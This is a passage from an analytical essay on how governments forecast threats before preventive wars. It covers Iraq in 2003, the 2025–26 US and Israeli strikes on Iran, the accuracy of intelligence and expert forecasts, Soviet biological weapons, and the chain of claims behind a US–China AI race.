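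Treating a 1 per cent chance as a certainty goes much further, because it removes the probability from the calculation. A government facing a 1 per cent chance of losing $5 trillion should pay up to $50 billion to eliminate the risk, but if it treats the loss as certain, it will pay up to $5 trillion. The doctrine also contradicts itself, because there was surely at least a 1 per cent chance that invading would lead to a disaster, and by the same rule the government should have treated that as certain too.

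The war cost far more than the White House expected. By 2014 Congress had approved about $815 billion for it, roughly 16 times the lower forecast. If a 1 per cent chance of an attack was enough to justify the war at the forecast cost, the chance would have had to be 16 per cent at the actual cost. Someone who thought Iraq had a 50 per cent chance of building a bomb, and then a 5 per cent chance of passing it to terrorists who managed to use it, would have put the chance of an attack at 2.5 per cent, enough to support the war at the forecast cost but not at the actual one. These figures leave out the deaths of about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians, and the rise of the Islamic State, which grew out of the insurgency.

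The intelligence agencies also gave the government reason to think that an invasion would make a terrorist attack more likely. They judged that Saddam was avoiding such attacks because he feared giving the United States a stronger cause for war, and that he might help al-Qaeda only if he was desperate and saw it as his last chance for revenge. They also thought he would probably use chemical or biological weapons in a war once he believed he had lost control for good. They had low confidence in these forecasts, but both were reasons to avoid leaving him with nothing to lose.

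### Whether a rational government could have invaded

Debs and Monteiro, whose model explains why states sometimes attack rivals that are not arming, argue that the Iraq War can be explained without assuming irrationality. The United States expected to defeat Iraq easily, as it had in 1991, and thought that deterring or removing a nuclear-armed Saddam would bring far greater losses. It could not be sure of detecting an Iraqi bomb in time, and after September 2001 it was less willing to accept that risk. UN inspectors returned in late 2002, but in Debs and Monteiro's view their results were ambiguous. The same reasoning explains why the United States did not attack North Korea, which really was building a bomb. War there would have been much more destructive because North Korea could have devastated South Korea with ordinary artillery. Debs and Monteiro do not endorse the invasion of Iraq,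 and they accept that their theory cannot explain why the Bush administration feared an Iraqi bomb so much.

David Lake, another political scientist, replied on the Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog. He agreed with much of this, including the explanation of North Korea, but denied that uncertainty about Iraq's weapons caused the war. Nearly everyone in the administration was convinced that Iraq was developing them, and Lake thinks psychological bias helps explain why. The administration also judged the war's effectiveness only by whether it would remove Saddam, and did not think realistically about the cost of governing Iraq afterwards. Lake suspects this omission was partly deliberate, because an honest estimate would have reduced public support for the war.

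The US government's handling of the inspections supports Lake's argument. On 7 March 2003 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and no evidence that Iraq wanted the aluminium tubes for anything but rockets. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, said he needed months to finish. US intelligence agencies had forecast that Iraq was at least four years from a bomb unless it could get fissile material from abroad. A government that was really unsure would have had good reason to wait for Blix, even if that meant keeping an army in Kuwait through the summer, but the invasion began 13 days after ElBaradei's report.

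Debs and Monteiro show that a careful government could have attacked Iraq by mistake if it had honestly estimated that the war would cost little and had no better way to learn about the weapons. But in March 2003, inspectors in Iraq were finding out whether it had a nuclear weapons program, and the United States had made no serious estimate of what the occupation would cost.

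## The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025 and again in February 2026. The first war lasted 12 days, and the second was still going on in December 2026. American intelligence agencies overstated the threat from Iraq in 2002 but were more careful about Iran. This time, President Donald Trump and his officials made claims that went well beyond the agencies' conclusions.

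### A country close to a bomb

On 25 March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, gave a Senate committee the joint view of 18 agencies. She said that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003 (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement for the SSCI As Prepared*, 2025). She added that Iran had more enriched uranium than ever, an amount "unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons", and that Iranians had begun to break a long taboo on discussing such weapons in public.

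Khamenei had chosen this position. He thought the ability to build a bomb would deter Iran's enemies without the drawbacks of building one, according to Zimmt's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* (2026). But a country close to a bomb may provoke a preventive attack, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026). In October 2024 Kamal Kharrazi, the head of an official foreign policy council in Tehran, said that Iran had the technical ability to make a weapon and that only Khamenei's stance prevented it.

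In June 2025 Trump said that Iran was "very close" to a nuclear weapon and that Gabbard was wrong. But both assessments could have been right, because his was about capability and hers was mainly about intention. Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme* (2026) reports that the agencies thought Iran could probably build a bomb in three to six months if it tried. Israel attacked on 13 June, and the United States then bombed nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan.

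### Breakout time

Much of the public argument was about breakout time, which is how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so. Before June 2025, Iran's breakout time was about a week.

Iran needed so little time to reach weapons grade because it had already done nearly all the enrichment work. Only about seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. To reach 60 per cent uranium-235, the level of Iran's most enriched material, centrifuges have to remove about 988 of the other 993 atoms. To go from there to 90 per cent, which is weapons grade, they have to remove only about four more.

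After a country has enriched uranium to weapons grade, it still has to build a weapon. The uranium leaves the centrifuges as a gas, so engineers have to turn it into metal, shape it and build a device that will set it off at the right moment. For a missile, the device must also be small enough to fit and strong enough to survive re-entry. The Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026) estimates that Iran would probably have needed up to six months to build warheads.

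Governments still have a good reason to watch breakout time. Large-scale uranium enrichment requires plants that inspectors can visit and aircraft can bomb, but the later work can be done in small workshops that are much easier to hide. A short breakout time therefore means that outsiders could miss their best chance to intervene, even though a bomb would take longer to build.

The June strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. American agencies then raised their estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb to between nine months and a year. But Iran still had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. Much of it was probably in tunnels at Isfahan. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told Congress that the tunnels were too deep for even the largest American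 conventional bomb to reach, so the attackers had aimed at the entrances.

### The claims of early 2026

Eight months later, officials began calling the danger urgent again. The table compares their claims, including two from *Assessing Trump's Claims on Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities*, with what intelligence officials and inspectors said.

| Date in 2026 | Public claim | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
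| 21 February | Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy: Iran is "probably a week away" from bomb-making material | CIA director, March 2026: Iran has been unable to enrich to 60 per cent since the June strikes |
| 24 February | Trump: Iran is working on missiles that will "soon" reach the United States | Defense Intelligence Agency, May 2025: possible by 2035, if Iran decides to build them |
| 24 February | Trump: Iran is "starting it all over" on nuclear weapons | Gabbard, March 2026: "no efforts" to rebuild enrichment |
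| 1 March | White House: Iran posed an "imminent nuclear threat" | Head of the IAEA, 3 March: Iran was not days or weeks from a bomb |

Witkoff's figure would have been about right in May 2025, but by February 2026 the plants it depended on were out of action. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, which opposed the war, said that rebuilding them would take years and that even with a few hidden centrifuges Iran would need months. The CIA director, John Ratcliffe, defended the war but described enrichment in much the same way. He told senators that Iran had been "unwilling and incapable" of reaching 60 per cent.

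Gabbard testified at the same Senate hearing, on 18 March. She wrote in her prepared remarks that the June strikes had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no efforts to rebuild it. When she spoke, she left this out and said instead that Iran had been "trying to recover from the severe damage" (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, 2026). When Senator Mark Warner asked her why, she said she had been running out of time, and he accused her of omitting the parts that contradicted the president (Defense One, 2026). When Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether "no efforts" was the intelligence agencies' assessment, she said yes (ABC News, *Gabbard avoids answering whether Iran posed an 'imminent threat'*, 2026).

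"No efforts" was probably too strong. Satellite images from January showed repairs at Natanz and Isfahan, and Zimmt writes that Iran was working to restore some enrichment capacity at Fordow and at Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz. Still, nobody produced evidence that Iran had resumed enrichment. Trump was also in an awkward position, because he had been saying since June that the programme was obliterated. Sherman (2026) pointed out that a White House document of November 2025 had said only that the strikes "significantly degraded" it.

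### Missiles that would "soon" reach America

The 2035 date comes from the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Golden Dome for America* (2025), which describes the threats a planned American missile shield would face. The agency wrote that Iran could use its space rockets to develop an intercontinental missile by 2035 if it chose to, and forecast that Iran could have 60 such missiles by then.

Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert at Middlebury College, warned that many critics of the war were misreading this to mean that Iran was ten years away from its first such missile. The agency had asked what the shield would face in 2035, when it was due to be fully working, rather than how soon Iran could build one missile. Lewis thought a single missile would take at least two to three years. Michael Singh, a former White House official, told Sherman that such timetables leave out possible help from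 other countries, and Iran's allies Russia, China and North Korea all have intercontinental missiles.

So the critics were wrong to treat 2035 as the earliest possible date, but "soon" was even less accurate. Even Lewis's estimate of two to three years started from the point when Iran decided to build the missile, and there was little evidence that Iran had decided to. Iran said it limited its missiles to a range of 2,000 km, and the United States is about 10,000 km away. At the March hearing the committee's Republican chairman, Tom Cotton, asked whether Iran might have had an intercontinental missile in as little as six months. Ratcliffe answered that "if left unimpeded, yes", Iran would be able to reach the United States, but he gave no date, according to Roll Call's *Threats hearing leaves unanswered questions on Iran war* (2026).

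### Who decides what is imminent

The day before the hearing, Joe Kent, who ran the government's counter-terrorism centre and reported to Gabbard, resigned over the war. Watkins reported in *The National* that Kent said Iran had posed no imminent threat and that Israel and parts of the media had deceived Trump into fighting. At the hearing, Ossoff asked Gabbard whether the agencies had judged that there was an imminent nuclear threat. She replied that only the president could determine what was imminent, and that it was "not the intelligence community's responsibility".

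The White House agreed with Gabbard. Its press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, wrote that the constitution gave the president the job of judging whether a threat is imminent, and that Trump had strong evidence that Iran was going to attack first. But scholars of intelligence interviewed for *Gabbard says president, not intelligence community, determines imminent threats* (Jacobson, 2026) said that the agencies advise on this question. Stephen Marrin of James Madison University said it is "absolutely" for them to assess how grave and how imminent a threat is.

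Marrin is right about the division of labour. The president decides whether to go to war, but whether an enemy is about to attack is a question of fact, which the intelligence agencies exist to answer. If only the president can answer it, nobody else in the government can tell him he is mistaken. Senators from both parties said they had heard no evidence that an imminent Iranian strike had prompted the war. Ratcliffe came closest to supporting the White House, saying that Iran had plans to hit American interests and posed an "immediate threat".

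On 2 March, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, gave a different account of the imminent threat. He said that "we knew there was going to be Israeli action" and that Iran would have responded by attacking American forces. This is closer to pre-emption than anything else the administration said. But in his account Iran's attack depended on Israel attacking first, and the United States could have tried to stop Israel.

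In April the State Department's legal adviser dropped the claim. In a memorandum reprinted by the Jewish Virtual Library as *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), he wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence", because it had been in an armed conflict with Iran since at least June 2025. He also argued that any test of imminence should consider how destructive nuclear weapons are and whether there would be later chances to stop them. A lawyer writing for Just Security called the memorandum unpersuasive and confused.

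The legal adviser's test would largely remove the distinction between pre-emption and prevention. An attack would count as imminent when the defender was about to lose its chance to act, even if the enemy was far from ready to attack. Governments that fight preventive wars nearly always believe they are about to lose that chance, so most of them could meet the test.

### The case for attacking

The best argument for the war was that Iran would soon be too dangerous to attack. Rubio said that in a year or a year and a half Iran would cross a "line of immunity", with so many short-range missiles and drones that nobody could stop it from doing as it liked. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, called these weapons a shield for nuclear blackmail. On this view, Iran could then build a bomb at leisure, so the time to act was while it was weak. The argument did not depend on Iran being weeks away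 from a bomb or having a missile that could reach America.

The evidence about missiles was fairly good. *Disrupting Iran's Nuclear Ambitions and Ballistic Missile Threats Against Americans* (2026), from the Senate Republican Leader's office, gives an estimate of 2,000 to 3,000 Iranian missiles that could reach American bases in the region. American officials said Iran was making 100 a month. At that rate it would have added 1,200 to 1,800 in the 12 to 18 months Rubio mentioned.

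Supporters of the war also had evidence of Iran's hostility. The legal adviser listed more than 100 attacks on American personnel and facilities in Iraq and Syria by Iran and its allies between 2021 and 2024, two large missile attacks on Israel in 2024, and decades of official calls for Israel's destruction. He argued that the last effective chance to prevent a nuclear attack comes before a hostile state has the weapon. Before June 2025, Iran was the only country without nuclear weapons that was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, far more than a power station needs.

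But by Rubio's own timetable, the United States could have waited. American and Iranian negotiators had met on 26 February and had scheduled technical talks for the following week. Oman's foreign minister, who was mediating, said that Iran had agreed to stop stockpiling enriched uranium, and told an American interviewer, "I think we have cracked that problem" (Dunlop 2026, *Questions cloud Trump's case for war against Iran*). He may have been too hopeful. American officials thought Iran was not serious, and Iran refused to discuss its missiles, so a nuclear agreement would not have stopped the buildup that worried Rubio. Even so, if an attack would remain feasible for another year, a few more weeks of talks would have carried little risk.

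Rubio also seems to have underestimated how much immunity Iran already had. Although American and Israeli attacks had weakened Iran, it responded to the war by choking off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about 20 per cent of the world's oil. Gabbard said the agencies had long expected Iran to use the strait as leverage, but she would not say whether she had warned Trump.

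### What the bombing achieved

In May 2026, after two months of war, American agencies still thought Iran needed nine months to a year to build a bomb. The attacks had mostly hit conventional military targets, and the enriched uranium had survived. By that estimate, the bombing had removed almost none of the nuclear danger, so even a certain forecast of an Iranian bomb could not meet the action threshold and justify the bombing.

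The war did more damage to Iran's conventional forces, though perhaps less than first appeared. Gabbard said in March that Iran's ability to project conventional power had "largely been destroyed". By May, secret American assessments had found that Iran had regained access to about 90 per cent of its underground missile facilities, including 30 of the 33 sites along the strait, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026).

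There is a stronger case that the strikes of June 2025 succeeded. They were estimated to set Iran's nuclear program back by only about six months, assuming that Iran started rebuilding immediately. But more than a year later, the agencies still saw no move to restart enrichment.

### A new leader who wants a warhead

The first strikes of the 2026 war killed Khamenei. American analysts had judged that the war was unlikely to bring down the regime. Within about a week, Iran's senior clerics chose Khamenei's son Mojtaba to succeed him, and Fortune (2026) described Mojtaba as probably even more hardline than his father.

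On 24 July *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence agencies believed the new leader was far more interested in nuclear weapons than his father had been. According to *The Jerusalem Post*'s summary, he wanted a thermonuclear warhead that would fit on a long-range missile. The agencies had limited evidence, much of it from before the war, and he had been in hiding since the strike that killed his father and wounded him.

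Supporters of the war can say this vindicates their forecast. If Mojtaba Khamenei wanted a bomb before February, the war did not cause him to want one. His father was 86 and would soon have needed a successor, perhaps one with the same views and more missiles to protect him.

The other reading is that the attackers helped make their forecast come true. The agencies believed that killing the elder Khamenei had intensified Iran's nuclear ambitions. If Kharrazi was right that only the leader's stance held Iran back, Israel and the United States removed that restraint. The earlier attack had already strengthened the Iranians who wanted a bomb. In September 2025, 71 members of parliament called for one, and the next month Ali Shamkhani, a former defence minister, said he wished he had backed building one in the 1990s.

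The second reading fits the evidence better, though it does not explain everything. Mojtaba Khamenei's earlier views show what he wanted, but the war put him in a position to act on them in 2026 and gave him a strong new reason to do so. Nobody knows whether he would have succeeded his father in peacetime. It is also too early to say the forecast has come true on either reading, since by July the agencies had seen no move to resume work on a weapon.

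In August, Zimmt thought the debate in Tehran was unresolved. Some Iranians doubt that a bomb would protect them, pointing out that Israel's nuclear weapons did not stop Iran from attacking it in 2024. Others now see control of the Strait of Hormuz as a better deterrent. But American officials might treat the new leader's ambitions as a reason for more bombing. On the evening the report appeared, Trump was meeting advisers to discuss escalating the war, according to Ynet's *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026).

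### The war in December 2026

The two sides agreed a truce on 7 April and signed a memorandum in June in which Iran repeated that it would not develop nuclear weapons. Both sides then violated the memorandum. After fighting resumed in the summer, a Carnegie Endowment analysis described it as effectively dead. Qatari mediators tried again in the autumn, and Reuters reported on 2 November that the talks had ended without a breakthrough.

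In early December the United States and Iran were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The American navy was blockading Iran's ports, while Iran claimed control of the strait and kept attacking ships. On 4 December an American F-16 went down there, apparently because another American aircraft targeted it by mistake.

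The war's most widespread harm has been economic, because the disruption in the strait set off a global energy crisis. The war has also made a settlement harder to reach. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said in December that whenever Iran had negotiated with the Americans, they had started a war or broken an agreement. Any lasting limit on Iran's nuclear programme would have to deal with the 440 kg of enriched uranium, whose location inspectors have been unable to verify since June 2025.

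## How accurate such forecasts have been

Between 1909 and 2026 governments acted, or decided not to act, on the thirteen forecasts in this table.

| Case | Forecast | Horizon | How it turned out | Action | Could anyone have checked first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval scare, 1909 | 17 German dreadnoughts by spring 1912 | 3 years | Too high; there were 10 | Four extra British battleships | Partly, by waiting until July |
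| Germany, 1914 | Russia unbeatable by 1917 | 3 years | Untestable once war began | War | Hardly |
| Rhineland, 1936 | Time would favour Britain | About 4 years | Right in the air, wrong on land | Britain and France waited | No |
| German bomb, 1939–42 | Germany might get one first | 3–4 years | Too high | Manhattan Project | Not in 1942, but by late 1944 |
| Soviet bomb, 1948 | Probably mid-1953 | 5 years | Too low; it came in 1949 | No attack | Partly, from calcium shipments |
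| Soviet threat, 1950 | 200 bombs by mid-1954, and perhaps an attack | 4 years | Bombs nearly right; no attack came | Arms buildup | No |
| Missile gap, 1958 | 500 Soviet ICBMs by 1961 or 1962 | 3–4 years | Too high; 4 in mid-1961 | Faster missile production | Yes, six months after the decision |
| Soviet cybernetics, 1962 | Computers running whole industries by 1970 | 8 years | Too high | A panel of experts | Yes, and the panel did |
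| Chinese bomb, 1963 | A test in 1964 or 1965 | 1–2 years | Right | No attack | Partly, from satellite photographs |
| Osirak, 1981 | Iraqi bombs within five years of startup | 5 years | Probably too high | Air strike | Largely, through foreign technicians |
| Fifth Generation, 1983 | Japan could dominate computing | About 10 years | Too high | Over $1 billion of research | Only the hardware |
| Iraq, 2002 | Weapons in stock, and a nuclear one by 2007–09 | Up to 7 years | Too high | Invasion | Yes, inspectors were doing so |
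| Iran, 2026 | Bomb-making material "a week away" | 1 week | Too high | War | Yes, by asking the intelligence agencies |

Eight of these forecasts exaggerated the danger, and only the one about the Soviet bomb clearly understated it. The forecasts behind the invasion of Iraq and the 2026 war on Iran were among the easiest to check.

### What recurs

The most common mistake was to estimate what a rival could build and then assume that it would build it, as happened with Soviet missiles in 1958. American agencies avoided this mistake in their March 2025 report on Iran.

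Forecasters also assumed that recent trends would continue. The Admiralty expected two early contracts to be followed by more, and Americans who had watched Japan take the lead in memory chips expected it to do the same with intelligent machines. But a simple projection can be more accurate than an adjusted one. Applying America's own timetable to the Soviet bomb gave nearly the right date, but analysts then made the forecast less accurate by adjusting it for a supposed shortage of uranium.

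Many of the forecasters, such as Mulliner and the US Air Force, had something to gain. That is a reason to check their forecasts but doesn't make them wrong. The US Army had an interest in low estimates of Soviet missiles, and it came closer to the truth. British analysts, working from much the same raw intelligence, did better than the Americans on Soviet ICBMs, though they did poorly on shorter-range missiles.

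Doubts about forecasts tended to be left out before the forecasts reached the public, as in 1909 and 2002. Konstantinos Nizamis, a retired Greek air force intelligence analyst, argues in Small Wars Journal's *The Negative and the Print* (2026) that dissent usually circulates inside intelligence organisations, but senior people discount it before it reaches decision-makers. But Wiesner's panel told the White House plainly that the cybernetics scare was baseless, and a summary of Robert Johnson's doubts about attacking China reached the president.

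### How well experts and officials judge odds

Thirteen well-known cases can't show how often forecasters are right. *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) says that measuring calibration takes hundreds of forecasts with known outcomes, and that most intelligence organisations do not track their own accuracy.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting forecasts from political experts and published the results in 2005. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* gives a typical question, which asked whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position after the next election. Each expert rated how likely each outcome was. Experts struggled to do better than outsiders even in their own fields, and had trouble beating a rule that assumed things would change at their usual rate. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in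 *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, point out that the original study did not show that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, although reviewers often claimed it did.

National security officials tend to be overconfident, even though making such judgements is part of their job. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports a survey of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO members and partner countries. Each put a probability on 30 to 40 statements, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true about 58 per cent of the time. When officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About two-thirds of them would have scored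 better by answering "50 per cent" to everything. Volunteers in a large forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence were only moderately overconfident. Events they called 95 per cent likely happened about 85 per cent of the time.

The officials also tended to believe whatever Friedman asked them about. He asked some how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 such pairs they added up to 110. So an official asked only "How likely is it that Iraq is building a bomb?" will tend to answer too high. Friedman recommends weighing several explanations at once, such as whether Iraq wanted its aluminium tubes for centrifuges, rockets or something else.

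Overconfidence on this scale could easily change a decision. Suppose a strike is worthwhile only if the probability of the danger is above 70 per cent. A minister who is told 90 per cent would order the strike, but should not if advisers who say 90 per cent are right only 58 per cent of the time. The true figure could be even lower for a rare event. Half the statements in Friedman's paired questions were true, whereas very few countries build a nuclear weapon in any given year.

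The survey collected quick answers, mostly about present facts, and officials would take more care over a real decision. But overconfidence was, if anything, worse on questions about the future, and leaders sometimes rely on intuition, as the Bush administration did when it assumed that Iraq would be easy to stabilise. It seems that overconfidence can be partly corrected, since officials who spent two minutes reading about earlier groups' overconfidence gave noticeably better answers.

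Written intelligence can be much more accurate. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined 1,514 forecasts that Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. If a probability above 50 per cent counts as a prediction that something will happen, 94 per cent of the forecasts were right. The analysts were too cautious, especially on hard and important questions. By Mandel and Barnes's correction, a forecast of 75 per cent should have been about 90 per cent.

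Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, replied that the Canadians had worked in favourable conditions. The Canadians had to defend their forecasts to managers, whereas Tetlock's experts were anonymous, and 96 per cent of the Canadian forecasts covered less than a year. Tetlock and Mellers also suspected that many of the questions were easy. A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, covered 2,013 forecasts. It again found them well calibrated but too cautious, and found no evidence that easy topics explained the good calibration. Accountability probably helps, but it does not guarantee accuracy, since the analysts who wrote the 2002 estimate on Iraq also had to answer to managers and other agencies.

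### Estimates of nuclear programmes

American estimates of other countries' nuclear weapons programmes look good or bad depending on what one counts. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery examined estimates of 16 suspected programmes, from wartime Germany to Iraq. According to Koch's *Weapons grade*, the estimates were too high for nine of the 16 countries. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper that also covers 16 countries, finds errors in both directions but many more overestimates, and attributes them mainly to the influence of policy. Montgomery and Adam Mount published a full study under a nearly identical title in 2014.

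Alex Bollfrass, who spent several years in government archives, reached a much more favourable conclusion. He wrote for Good Authority that American and British estimates of nuclear programmes were right well over 90 per cent of the time, and that since the 1960s underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates. He also found that estimates were better where international inspectors were working, even though the inspectors checked only sites the country had declared.

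They probably disagree partly because they counted different things. Most estimates of most countries are unremarkable, so scoring every estimate gives a high success rate. Montgomery's sample contains only countries under suspicion. His figure is more relevant to a government considering a strike, because only suspected countries are likely targets. But what he counts as an overestimate may be a real programme that moved more slowly than analysts thought, rather than a false alarm. North Korea, one of his nine, tested a bomb in 2006. In 2010 he was also sceptical of American warnings that the country had a serious uranium enrichment programme. That November, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a plant that it said had 2,000 centrifuges.

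### Ten years ahead

Most of the evidence for good forecasting covers short periods. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, notes that most forecasts by Tetlock's team in the tournament ran for one to six months, and that "long-term" in Tetlock's 2005 results usually meant three to five years. He also looked for older forecasts of ten years or more but learned little from them, because few came with probabilities and many were too vague to score, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use by 1988.

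The present is a good guide to the next few months, because armies and governments seldom change much in that time. Over ten years, a rival will make decisions it has not yet considered, some in response to what its opponents do. Errors also accumulate. If a ten-year forecast depends on one new judgment each year, and each has a 94 per cent chance of being right, all ten will be right only 54 per cent of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

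People also find it hard to add up risk over time. If an event has the same chance f of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

1 − (1 − f)ᵀ

A risk of 5 per cent a year amounts to a risk of about 40 per cent over a decade. Tetlock and colleagues warn that someone who has decided a regime is aggressive may give much the same probability for the next five years as for the next 25.

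Some decade-long forecasts have been fairly accurate, though. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, scored close to 200 American judgments, made between 1957 and 1966, about whether other countries would seek nuclear weapons. By default they looked ten years ahead, and nearly 80 per cent were right. Predictions that a country would seek the bomb improved from 44 per cent right in 1957 and 1958 to 84 per cent right between 1960 and 1966, according to Miller's *Online Appendix for "Learning to Predict Proliferation"*. Miller thinks analysts learned from having wrongly expected countries such as Sweden, Italy and Japan to want nuclear weapons. Only around 30 of the judgments concerned hostile states, so the results are weaker evidence about forecasting a secretive rival.

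Tetlock had asked a few people for longer forecasts, 13 in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and by 2022 he could score them. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the average probabilities that specialists in nuclear proliferation gave for countries openly testing a bomb within 25 years. They gave 0.75 for India, 0.72 for North Korea and 0.71 for Pakistan, which all did so, and 0.52 for Iran, 0.37 for Iraq and 0.05 for Japan, which did not. On changes to national borders, specialists did no better than anyone else, and everyone's accuracy declined faster with time than on proliferation. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggests that this is because nuclear proliferation has fairly regular causes, while borders change for many local reasons. If he is right, there is little reason to expect the same skill in forecasting a technology that nobody has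 built yet.

Tetlock and colleagues also calculated what would happen if a government acted whenever the specialists' five-year probability reached 0.3. It would catch 82 per cent of the new nuclear states and raise false alarms about only 4 per cent of the others. These rates are a weaker basis for preventive action than they seem, because the only country in the study that tested a bomb within five years of a forecast was Pakistan, in 1998. The 82 per cent therefore probably means that nine of the eleven specialists in the 1997 group gave Pakistan a probability of at least 0.3. When a danger is rare, most alarms can be false even if the forecasters are good. The specialists made about 300 other five-year forecasts, so a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent means about a dozen false alarms, more than the number of correct ones.

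### Cases that leave no record

To judge how far to trust a warning, one would need to know how often analysts were right and wrong, both when they gave warnings and when they didn't. Historians mostly write about false warnings and missed attacks. Bollfrass observes that official inquiries and journalists also expose failures and pay little attention to ordinary competence. The thirteen cases in the table have a similar bias, since most are famous because someone took a drastic step or wanted to. The eight overestimates among them therefore don't show how often such forecasts are wrong in general.

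Successful prevention is especially hard to see. American pressure helped stop Taiwan and South Korea from developing nuclear weapons in the 1970s and 1980s. An analyst who had predicted a Taiwanese bomb would now be scored as wrong, although such warnings may be why there isn't one. Tetlock and colleagues count Iran as a country that did not get the bomb, but they acknowledge that it came close and that nobody knows how close. But threats that a government ignored and that came to nothing leave even less evidence, because nobody holds an inquiry into a war that did not happen. It is unclear whether including the missing cases would make forecasts look more or less accurate.

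Past failures also distort later forecasts. In October 1973 Israeli military intelligence judged an Egyptian and Syrian attack virtually impossible, but the two countries attacked that month. Nizamis argues that this shock taught Israel to treat every major threat as existential, which led it to overestimate the threat from Iran in 2026. That explanation is too simple, since Iran's missiles and hostility were real, and he calls his findings on 2026 provisional. But Tetlock and Mellers describe a similar habit in intelligence agencies generally. After politicians blame an agency for a mistake, the easiest response is to avoid repeating it, which replaces missed threats with false alarms without improving accuracy. American analysts did much the same with Iraq after 1991.

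### Soviet biological weapons

States can also fail to believe that a rival has stopped. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. His government thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal, so he asked for nothing in return. The army destroyed its stocks, and many of its laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland switched to cancer research. In 1972 both superpowers signed a treaty that banned such weapons but had no system of inspections.

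The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at its peak. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation founded in the early 1970s. Ken Alibek, who became its deputy head, later wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and assumed the Americans had simply hidden their work better. Anyone who assumes this can interpret each laboratory closure as further concealment, much as American analysts in 2002 took their failure to find Iraqi weapons as a sign that Iraq was hiding them.

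The United States may have encouraged the mistake. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that American counter-intelligence used double agents to persuade Moscow that a secret biological programme still existed. The evidence is incomplete, but if he is right, counter-intelligence was undermining the restraint that another part of the government had announced.

Disbelief was one of several motives. Soviet biologists wanted money for modern genetics, which had suffered badly under Stalin, and they could get it by promising new weapons. The armed forces wanted the weapons, and a treaty without inspections made cheating fairly safe. Once many jobs depended on the programme, it also suited the people who held them to believe that the Americans had one too.

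For much of the 1970s and 1980s, American intelligence missed most of the Soviet biological weapons programme, and Soviet officials wrongly believed that the United States had one too. American intelligence suspected a treaty violation after anthrax escaped from a military site at Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, but some Western scientists accepted the Soviet explanation that the victims had eaten bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

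In December 1991 Alibek joined a Soviet delegation that inspected Fort Detrick and other American sites. He found no weapons programme, and the visit convinced him that none existed, although 22 years of American statements had failed to do so. By his account, officials in Moscow still wanted a report saying that there was one.

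## What is claimed about a US–China AI race

American politicians and technology executives often say that the United States is racing China to build the most advanced AI and cannot afford to come second. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's version: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" This sounds like a single forecast, but anyone who acts on it is relying on five claims:

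1. China is close behind the United States.
2. China is trying to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, or superintelligence.
3. The first country to get there would gain a decisive advantage, a lead so large that it could impose terms on all its rivals.
4. That advantage would last.
5. The action someone is proposing would secure it for the United States.

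Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each of the five claims, assuming the ones before it are true, should be only 33 per cent sure that all five are true. Some of the claims also make others less likely. If Chinese companies can copy American models within months, China is close behind, but an American lead is unlikely to last.

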